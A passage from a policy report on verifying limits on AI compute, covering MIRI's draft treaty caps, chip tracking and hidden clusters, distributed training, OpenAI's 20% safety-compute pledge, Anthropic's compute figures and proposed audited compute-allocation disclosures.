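Newer training methods weaken this argument because they share updates less often and compress them first. The article on slowing AI training offers a guess that developers would need at least a year to work around strict limits, if they could at all. But this assumes that AI does not greatly speed up the research, which is optimistic for the companies that an agreement would restrict.

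A more basic objection is that inference can be part of training. Reinforcement learning trains a model on attempts that the model generates. If generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on one takes six, a developer that generates ten attempts for every one it trains on uses 20 of every 26 operations, or 77%, for generation. An approved data centre could do all the generation and pass every recomputation check, while a much smaller hidden site could do the rest.

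Defenders of inference-only checks can point out that the developer could not load its updated model into the approved data centre. All of the attempts would therefore come from the old model, and they would become less useful as the new one improved. But the developer could still use them to train a separate model by distillation. Preventing that would require limiting how much text leaves the data centre or recognising text that someone intends to use for training. Limits would restrict ordinary customers, and trying to recognise training text would bring back the problem of false alarms.

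The boundary between training a model and running it may also become less clear. If future products update their weights as people use them, a rule that allows only fixed models would ban those products, while a looser rule would allow some training.

Cankaya would verify inference first and rely on tests of finished models until methods for checking training are ready. That order makes sense for an agreement that stops nearly all large training runs, because verifiers would mainly need evidence that chips were running old models. But under a cap on training compute, verifiers also have to examine the training that the cap allows. Tests of a finished model can measure its abilities but cannot establish whether the developer used 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP to train it.

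## Treaty caps and the counting of chips

Verifiers can expose a false log by rerunning a sample of a data centre's work, but this does not reveal undeclared data centres. To check compliance with an international cap on training compute, they would first have to find the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes the full text of a draft treaty meant to make this possible.

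They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that sees superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, as a threat to human survival. Their treaty would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, but people could keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead it. The drafters accept that neither government is currently willing to sign.

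### The limits in MIRI's draft

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report and approval by American and Chinese inspectors; approved methods only |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

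A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is low by current standards. DeepSeek used about three times as much to train V3, and Meta used about 38 times as much to train Llama 3.1 405B. Scher and colleagues set the cap low to leave room for improvements in algorithms, and they describe all their numbers as guesses. The treaty's technical body could exempt some larger projects, such as those in medicine or self-driving cars.

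The separate limit for older models exists because developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 and published the weights of many of them. A treaty cannot take those weights back, but it could stop people from improving the models much further.

The limit on clusters is meant to stop people from using undeclared chips to exceed the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, they would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. The cluster limit gives much weaker protection against further training of older models, because 16 H100s running at the same speed would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, and their owner would not have to declare them.

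### Changing the limits

The technical body would test models trained within the limits to measure how capable models trained with a given amount of compute have become. If the results were worrying, the body's director-general could change the training caps or the cluster limit immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The council's only members at first would be the United States and China, and either could veto a change. The parties would also hold a review conference every three years.

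This procedure is much quicker than renegotiating a treaty. The veto would stop either government from loosening the limits alone under commercial pressure, but it would also let a government that benefits from an outdated limit keep it in place.

The council would also have to agree on every "challenge inspection", a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. Read literally, this means that China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries could still gather their own intelligence. The draft also allows sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes against a project that seems to be building superintelligence. Those penalties could deter cheating, but a government would want very good evidence before using them.

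### Why the draft restricts research

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, about five H100s could do next year what 16 can do now, and fewer than two would be enough the year after. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the drafters consider impractical and wrong.

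Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. A similar advance could undermine the treaty with little warning.

The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, a group small enough to monitor.

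The drafters concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice. The cap therefore depends on a research ban, which counting chips cannot verify. The ban has also become harder to enforce since 2025, when the drafters wrote that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to such research. AI now does a growing share of research at the leading companies, so verifiers would have to monitor the work of approved models as well as that of people.

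### Aguirre's higher caps

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for inference. Developers would need a licence for training above 10²⁵ FLOP or inference above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares his limits with those in other proposals.

Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times MIRI's and about 26 times the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. His inference cap covers work that a training cap misses, but it is high. It equals the speed at which the 2023 executive order required owners to report a cluster, and a model with a trillion parameters could in principle generate 50 million tokens per second without exceeding it.

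Inspectors would also face very different tasks under the two training caps. Under the assumptions MIRI uses for its 16 chips, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP in a year. Breaking MIRI's cap within a year would take 32 hidden H100s, and breaking Aguirre's 32,000.

### Compute accounting

Baker and colleagues call their general method "compute accounting". To show that it is complying, a country traces all of its large-scale compute to permitted uses. Accounting for electricity or algorithms instead would require more intrusive checks, because electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up almost no physical space.

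The accounts can fail in four ways: a description is false, nobody notices that an honest description covers banned work, declared chips do unreported work, or some chips are never declared. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater will choose the route least likely to be detected, so excellent checks on declared data centres add little if hidden ones are easy to build.

They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in theory address all four problems:

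- security features inside AI chips, such as attestation
- network taps
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs of activity
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Combining the layers is valuable because they fail for different reasons. A state might find a flaw in a chip's security, for example, but exploiting it would involve engineers who could report the scheme. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If 300 people knew about a secret project and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. A government could lower both figures by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely. AI could also reduce the number of people a project needs.

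The lower the cap, the more of a data centre's chip time verifiers have to explain. A declared data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. At 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, about 281,000 of them are enough to reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Verifiers would therefore have to explain more than 96% of the chips' time to rule out a breach in one month. For a data centre ten times as large, the figure would be more than 99.6%.

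Baker and colleagues did not design their system for such a low cap. They define large-scale use as thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and they expect external sensors to leave a margin of error. Two thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 15 times what MIRI would allow.

### Following chips from the factory

Chips are easiest to count where they are made, because few companies make them or their parts. Only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from manufacture through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared facility. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

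Each country would then submit a register of its covered clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips, and their serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction, since someone might otherwise repair them in secret.

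Existing chips would need to be consolidated separately. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters would have to move them into shared facilities and use them remotely. Governments could offer to buy chips or subsidise their electricity. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only MIRI's required this consolidation. Another of the eight, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, includes a chip registry, factory inspections and satellite surveillance, but leaves the compute limit for negotiators to decide.

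The draft gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate all covered clusters, but an appendix sets out a more gradual schedule. Authorities would find clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. The deadlines roughly match the time a cluster at each cutoff would need to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 12 days for 1,000 H100s.

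Clusters just below each cutoff are a problem. If an owner ignored the duty to report 900 H100s, the authorities might not find them until day 100. By then the chips could have performed 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost eight times the cap.

### What a hidden stock of chips could train

The training that hidden chips allow depends on how many there are and how long they run. For H100s using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation,

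C ≈ 8.55 × 10¹⁹ × chips × days

where C is the total in FLOP. Five hundred hidden chips running for 200 days would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than eight times MIRI's cap and less than 1% of Aguirre's.

| Hidden H100s | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI) | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | 117 days | 320 years |
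| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 2.8 hours | 117 days |

These times assume that all the chips can work together efficiently and that the developer has enough data. Newer chips would shorten them. Under MIRI's cap, a developer with a large hidden site could finish the banned run before anyone had organised an inspection. Under Aguirre's cap, even a site with 100,000 chips would have to stay hidden for about four months.

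### Searching for undeclared sites

Inspectors can use satellites to look for undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is deliberately concealing them. The main clue is cooling equipment. A site of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles what a hospital or hotel might have. At 100, the whole data centre fits inside a 12-metre container.

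Their cutoff rests largely on one open-source study, in which a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could fully rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Electricity records can also help identify data centres, which use a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. Cryptocurrency mines, metal smelters and chip factories also have steady demand, so an inspector would still have to visit to tell them apart. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW, which is a manageable number to check. Between 10,000 and 30,000 are above 0.1 MW, but millions of ordinary businesses also use about that much power.

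Checking purchase records depends less on a site's size than searching for data centres does. Investigators could compare manufacturers' sales with the register and ask buyers to account for any missing chips. They could also question the people who build and cool data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because several small sites may be able to act as one large one.

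The evidence supports that preference and favours a high cap. Koopmanschap and Barten find that monitoring known chips and tracking new ones remain feasible as the relevant cluster gets smaller, but finding hidden clusters does not. Violating Aguirre's cap within a year would require a site that satellites could probably see, while a few servers in an ordinary building could violate MIRI's. MIRI's drafters chose the lower cap because they consider it safer, but its safety depends on much better detection than anyone has demonstrated.

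### Chips that are already missing

The most immediate objection is that many chips have left the factory without anyone tracking them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI has traced only 15% of the total to specific buildings.

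Smuggling accounts for part of the gap. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. With a range that wide, a treaty inspector who found 100,000 smuggled chips could not tell whether there were more to find.

Scher and colleagues disagree with people who say a treaty could track only new chips because these will soon far outnumber the old ones. They argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. If a million chips were missing and 1% of them were together in one place, that 1% could reach MIRI's cap in 28 hours.

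A better reply is that the stock of missing chips would stop growing if inspectors tracked all new production. They would have to find the old chips only once, and AI chips typically remain in use for only a few years. Tracking would therefore make the treaty more reliable over time. The early years would be the most dangerous, especially under a low cap.

### Training across scattered sites

Even a complete list of large data centres may not be enough to enforce a treaty cap, because developers are learning to train models across many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculated that a well-funded developer could exceed MIRI's cap using only sites too small to require registration, although this would cost more than using one data centre. Rahman works at MIRI, so the criticism comes from a supporter of the treaty's aims.

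The calculation goes beyond what anyone has publicly demonstrated at the largest scales. The biggest published training run with this family of methods took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of MIRI's cap. Rahman is confident that such training can exceed existing and proposed thresholds but much less certain about its efficiency above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Scattered training wastes some compute, so it requires more chips in total, all of which a developer has to obtain and hide. This makes a chip registry more useful. Rahman recommends combining registries with rewards for whistleblowers, challenge inspections, conventional intelligence work, and limits on both the memory and the speed of unregistered clusters. MIRI's draft already counts memory, and its research ban covers new methods for scattered training, but the ban cannot withdraw methods that researchers have already published.

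Ansari describes a more pessimistic view, in which governing AI compute would eventually require controlling distributed computing in general. If distributed training keeps improving, large training runs could stop being easy to detect within a decade. Registries would delay this, but only for registered chips.

### Chips made in China

Much of the case for tracking production relies on TSMC and a few other suppliers dominating the supply chain, but China is building its own. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, for example, combines 384 Chinese AI chips, with a total 16-bit speed equal to that of about 233 H100s. American sales records would not show how many such systems exist.

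Scher and colleagues reply that a treaty would place inspectors in Chinese factories as well as foreign ones. They cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed 13 years of inspections at former production sites. Koopmanschap and Barten add that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because such factories are too large and complex. Secret factories would become more practical as weaker chips became sufficient for dangerous models, but they would still be easier to find than the data centres that used their chips.

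This works well for future production if China agrees to the inspections, but it does less to establish how many chips China has already made. Inspectors could compare factory records with deliveries of memory and manufacturing equipment, but China would have produced those records itself before the treaty existed.

### Inspections as a cover for spying

Coe and Vaynman's explanation for the rarity of arms control applies strongly here. For any training run above 10²² FLOP, MIRI's draft requires the developer to give inspectors supervised access to all its code and data. The technical body would also pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments.

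The draft includes some protections. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of a training facility, and both the inspected country and the country that requested a challenge inspection would have to approve the inspectors. Baker and colleagues also note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though the locations could have helped an attacker choose targets.

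Military and intelligence data centres are harder to accommodate. The draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. Governments would probably insist on this, but it would give a state that wanted to cheat an obvious place to do so. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would have to make up for the weaker inspections, but they may be least effective inside a secret military facility.

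### How soon verification could start

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately if governments let them in, and that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Most of the other methods they reviewed need years of research. One exception is a second processor that monitors an AI chip. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

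MIRI's draft relies on an estimate that security features able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Manufacturers would then have to produce new chips, or engineers would have to modify existing ones. The drafters think modifications could take one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely at first on inspectors in data centres and factories, investigators with sales records, and staff willing to report a violation. If inspectors could not establish what a group of chips was doing, MIRI's draft would require the owner to switch them off. Verifying that a chip is off is far easier than verifying what it computes, but the owner would lose the use of chips that may have been used only for permitted work.

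## Company pledges and disclosures about shares of compute

No government has agreed to a treaty cap on compute, but AI companies have made public statements about how they divide their compute. If a company promises 20% of its compute to safety research, an outsider can check the promise only by knowing how much compute went to safety, which work counts as safety, and what total the 20% is a share of. The choice of total can change the amount of compute promised more than the percentage does.

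### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, would lead the team. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, had both left by May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, it never received anything close to 20%. Its share of OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets was far smaller than promised, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra GPU time between budgets. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes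 been "struggling for compute".

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike's posts by thanking him and promising to keep raising the standard of safety work. The passages Kahn quotes from their reply do not mention the 20%.

Only people inside OpenAI could see how much compute the team received, and they had reasons to keep quiet. Departing employees had to sign an agreement that let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their shares, their jobs or both. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was changing its paperwork.

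### What 20% could mean

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

The rough totals in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) show how much this matters. It estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The table uses the 2023 figure for the compute OpenAI had "secured to date". That figure may be too high, since OpenAI made the pledge in July, or too low, if "secured" included chips it had ordered but not yet received.

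| Reading of the pledge | H100-equivalents owed, end of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Share of OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of 2023 compute, every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1.2% |
| 5% of 2023 compute, every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% of 2023 compute for three years, then 17% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.06% |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 20,000 | 80,000 | 340,000 | 20% |

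By the end of 2025, the most generous reading of OpenAI's pledge requires 340 times as much compute as the least generous. The words "to date" rule out the most generous reading, but the South China Morning Post left them out and reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". Without those words, the amount of compute required by the end of 2025 could be 17 times as large.

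Under the other three readings, the pledge is for a fixed amount of compute, which becomes a smaller share as the company's total compute grows. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, an amount that starts at 20% of the total would be 5% of it after one year and 1.25% after two.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise also depends on the reading. If it owed 20% every year, Kahn's sources describe a clear breach. If it owed 5%, the answer depends on exactly how much the team received, which Kahn does not report. Under the third reading, OpenAI could still keep its promise by providing most of the compute in the year to July 2027. OpenAI also wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", so it might count other teams' compute toward the promise.

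The evidence still suggests that OpenAI did not treat the pledge as binding. A company that intended to keep it would have needed a way to count the compute, and would have had little reason to keep refusing requests from a team so far below 20%.

Delaying safety compute could also make it less useful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among customers, safety research and research that makes its AI more capable. In the main scenario, if the extra safety compute is taken from the customers' share, it is better to provide more of it early. Doing so lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk is lower to begin with. These numbers rest on assumptions about how much safety research helps, which nobody has measured well. The reason for starting early is easier to accept, since safety research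 can only reduce the risk from a powerful model if the results arrive in time.

Gan also finds that a lab loses little by committing to a constant share before it knows how productive safety research will be, unless that research also makes AI more capable. Uncertainty about the research is therefore a weak reason to keep a pledge vague.

### Anthropic's figures for July 2026

Anthropic published figures on its own use of compute on 17 September 2026, a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics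 to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July, and that AI-driven R&D used about 12%. Adding the two figures could count some compute twice, because an AI agent running a safety experiment might belong in both groups.

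The 6% is a share of R&D compute, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's 20%. Epoch AI thinks most of Anthropic's spending on compute in 2025 went to research and training. If R&D accounted for 60% of Anthropic's compute, safety work would have used 3.6% of the total. Epoch AI estimates that total at about 1.1 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, depending on the mix of chips. At 1.2 million, 3.6% is about 43,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what OpenAI would have to provide if it had promised 20% of its 2023 compute every year. Anthropic probably had more chips by July 2026, so the true number may be higher.

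Safety's share of R&D compute can also change when safety research does not. Imagine a company that uses 600,000 chips for R&D, 36,000 (6%) of them for safety. When a large training run ends, it moves 200,000 of the other R&D chips to serving customers. The safety share rises to 9%, though the safety researchers still have the same 36,000 chips. A single week could come before or after such a change, so an average over several months would be a better baseline for a promise.

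Anthropic has not promised to keep either share at any level, so changing them would not breach a commitment. It expects both to shift if companies coordinate on slowing down. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents. Either could become a commitment, but the company would first need a firm rule for classifying its work.

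In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a rule that would still slow AI progress if companies relabelled their work to avoid it. The simplest such rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but companies could then not use their remaining compute for safety. Westover and Sheffield propose a narrower definition that counts doubtful cases as capabilities work, which makes cheating harder but misclassifies some useful safety research. They accept that no definition can perfectly separate work that makes AI more capable from work that does not.

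### Checks from inside Anthropic

Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations much the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor measures such as compute allocation. They could see a breach that others outside the company could not detect, but they might not be able to publish the evidence.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which is a different question from how the company divides its compute. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

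METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from competitors. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

That right is valuable because it lets readers know that evidence is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR relies on AI companies for access. It accepts donations but no payment from the companies, though they give it free use of their models. If an evaluator reported that a company had broken a promise about compute and the company disagreed, the public might see both conclusions but few of the numbers behind them.

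### What outsiders can reconstruct

Outsiders have to estimate OpenAI's total compute from its electrical capacity or its spending. The electricity estimate depends heavily on the mix of chips. One gigawatt can run about 690,000 H100s or about 480,000 of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips, which are equivalent to 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI infers the mix from NVIDIA's sales in each period.

The two methods agree closely for the end of 2025 but less well for the end of 2024, when the power method gives 384,000 H100-equivalents and the spending method gives 506,000, about a third more.

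Anthropic's capacity is harder to estimate. The main figure, 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comes from an OpenAI memo to its investors, and OpenAI may have had reasons to understate a competitor's capacity. That figure is about 74% of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year ($6.8 billion compared with $16.3 billion). Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, but Epoch AI cannot tell which.

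These estimates also go out of date quickly. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At a growth rate of fourfold per year, this spending doubles every six months.

There is no settled rule for which chips count toward a company's compute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI does not pay for, so Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total. It includes similar chips in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for them. Counting Microsoft's chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, in which case a pledge of 20% of its compute at the end of 2025 would require up to 425,000 H100-equivalents instead of 340,000. A company could therefore shrink its obligation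 by changing who pays for the chips.

None of this evidence shows how much compute goes to safety, since the same chips can run safety experiments or train a more capable model. The pledged amounts can also be tiny compared with the uncertainty in outside estimates of a company's total compute. Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 is 940,000 H100-equivalents wide, 47 times the 20,000 that OpenAI would have to provide under the first reading of its pledge. The outside estimates would look the same whether OpenAI provided all of that compute or none of it.

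### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with the White House in September 2026. The accord contained four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies have since agreed on a timetable with the government's AI task force.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

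A journalist or official could easily check whether a company had met the 1 January deadline for hiring an auditor by asking for the auditor's name. But the accord sets no penalty for missing the deadline and no date by which auditors must finish their work. A company could also keep its promise by hiring an auditor for a very narrow task. The promise about board meetings is weaker still, because it only requires a company to aim to hold one.

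None of the dated commitments concerns compute. To check a promised share of compute, a company's auditor would need records of which work ran on which chips, a rule for classifying that work, and an agreed total. Some of those records may belong to cloud providers. The auditor might therefore also need cooperation from Microsoft and Amazon, which own many of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent and are not among the six signatories.

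Two other proposals would give auditors or the public more to check. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls for companies to publish regular, audited reports on how they use their compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses limits based on how well a model predicts text, which would not require anyone to divide compute into categories.

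## Audited compute reports and California's proposed research cap

OpenAI made its 20% pledge without a clear method for calculating the share. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2040*, proposed a method that every leading AI company could use. Each company would regularly publish how it divides its compute, and an outside auditor would check the figures. The group calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures. A California bill, SB 27, would require similar reports and cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for research on advanced AI.

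Lifland argues that almost any plan to slow AI development needs audited compute reports, even a plan that never mentions compute. Without them, a company that promised to delay a training run or to monitor its AI agents closely could use unmonitored chips to break that promise. An auditor therefore has to look for undeclared chips as well as check the declared ones.

### From a log to a published report

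Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company would produce a report.

1. The company logs every job on its chips in one database, with the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time. For a research job, the log also names the owner, the code and the data, and any AI agent that started it. For a customer's request, it gives the model, the amount of text and whether the result will feed into training. One sample entry is a research job that took 96,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's GB200 chips.
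2. The company converts the hours on different chips into a single unit, such as H100-equivalents.
3. AI classifiers and human staff sort the jobs into "capabilities" work, which makes AI more capable, and everything else. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms, preparing data, training better models and running AI agents that help with any of these. The company also estimates how much compute was idle because of breakdowns, spare chips or new equipment not yet in use.
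4. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. It also publishes its method, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. Readers also get descriptions of, say, 30 projects that the company did not count as capabilities work. The company picks these at random, giving projects that used more compute a higher chance of selection.
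5. An independent auditor verifies the report.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures somewhere false statements carry a penalty. They suggest starting with the safety framework that SB 53 already requires of large developers, then moving to financial filings.

### The example figures and the 15% cap

The proposal includes an imaginary company's report before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

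| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that the company also trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Checking customers' use for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer work that feeds into training counts towards capabilities, so the capabilities totals are 66% before and 20% after. The "before" total is higher than Epoch AI's estimate that research and development used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

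In their blog post on the proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use the term for a period in which AI systems do the work of improving AI and progress becomes extremely fast. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty. They say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

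Cutting research from 66% to 15% of a company's compute would reduce its research compute by a factor of 4.4. If progress slowed in proportion, three and a half months of research at the old pace would take about 15 months, a delay of roughly a year. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because researchers would drop their least useful experiments first and because the 15% would grow as the company's total compute grew.

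The group's earlier modelling also shows how much these estimates depend on assumptions. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed minimum shares of compute instead of a cap, with 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. It assumed that the rule would start once AI could fully automate software engineering, and that progress would otherwise match group members' median forecasts. It also assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which would mean that half of the effective capabilities research came from work the company had labelled as safety.

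### Why limit research as well as training runs?

A cap on research covers much more than a cap on training runs. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a June 2026 essay that supports research caps, puts final training runs at about 10% of research compute, though this figure comes mainly from one estimate for one company in one year. Most of the rest goes to experiments and generating data, work through which companies find better algorithms.

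Lifland argues that if a government delayed only large training runs, companies would keep improving their algorithms in the meantime. When the delay ended, they could use all those improvements at once, and AI might advance suddenly. Competitors could also steal the unused improvements. The essay agrees with him about research but would keep a separate cap on individual training runs as a backstop, because a company could otherwise use its whole research allowance on a single enormous run. Large runs are also harder to disguise.

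### How much error an audit could leave

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies strong reasons to get around it. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. This is an estimate for a proposed system, and a trial at a real company could produce a different figure.

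If the 6% means six percentage points of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%. That is less than a third of the 66% in the example, so the audit would confirm that the company had made a deep cut. But 21% is 40% more research compute than the cap allows, which would matter to a rival that was keeping to 15%. If the 6% applies to the reported figure, the true share would be at most about 16%, and the company would gain very little by cheating.

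The auditor also has to see all of the relevant work. Dean and Larsen worry most about research on computers outside the company and about capabilities work that the company has misclassified. Either can happen without an outright lie, since managers under pressure to meet a target may start to interpret the rules loosely. Dean and Larsen recommend that each report state explicitly that the company is doing neither. They accept that executives might still deceive the auditor, or staff might conspire without the leadership's knowledge.

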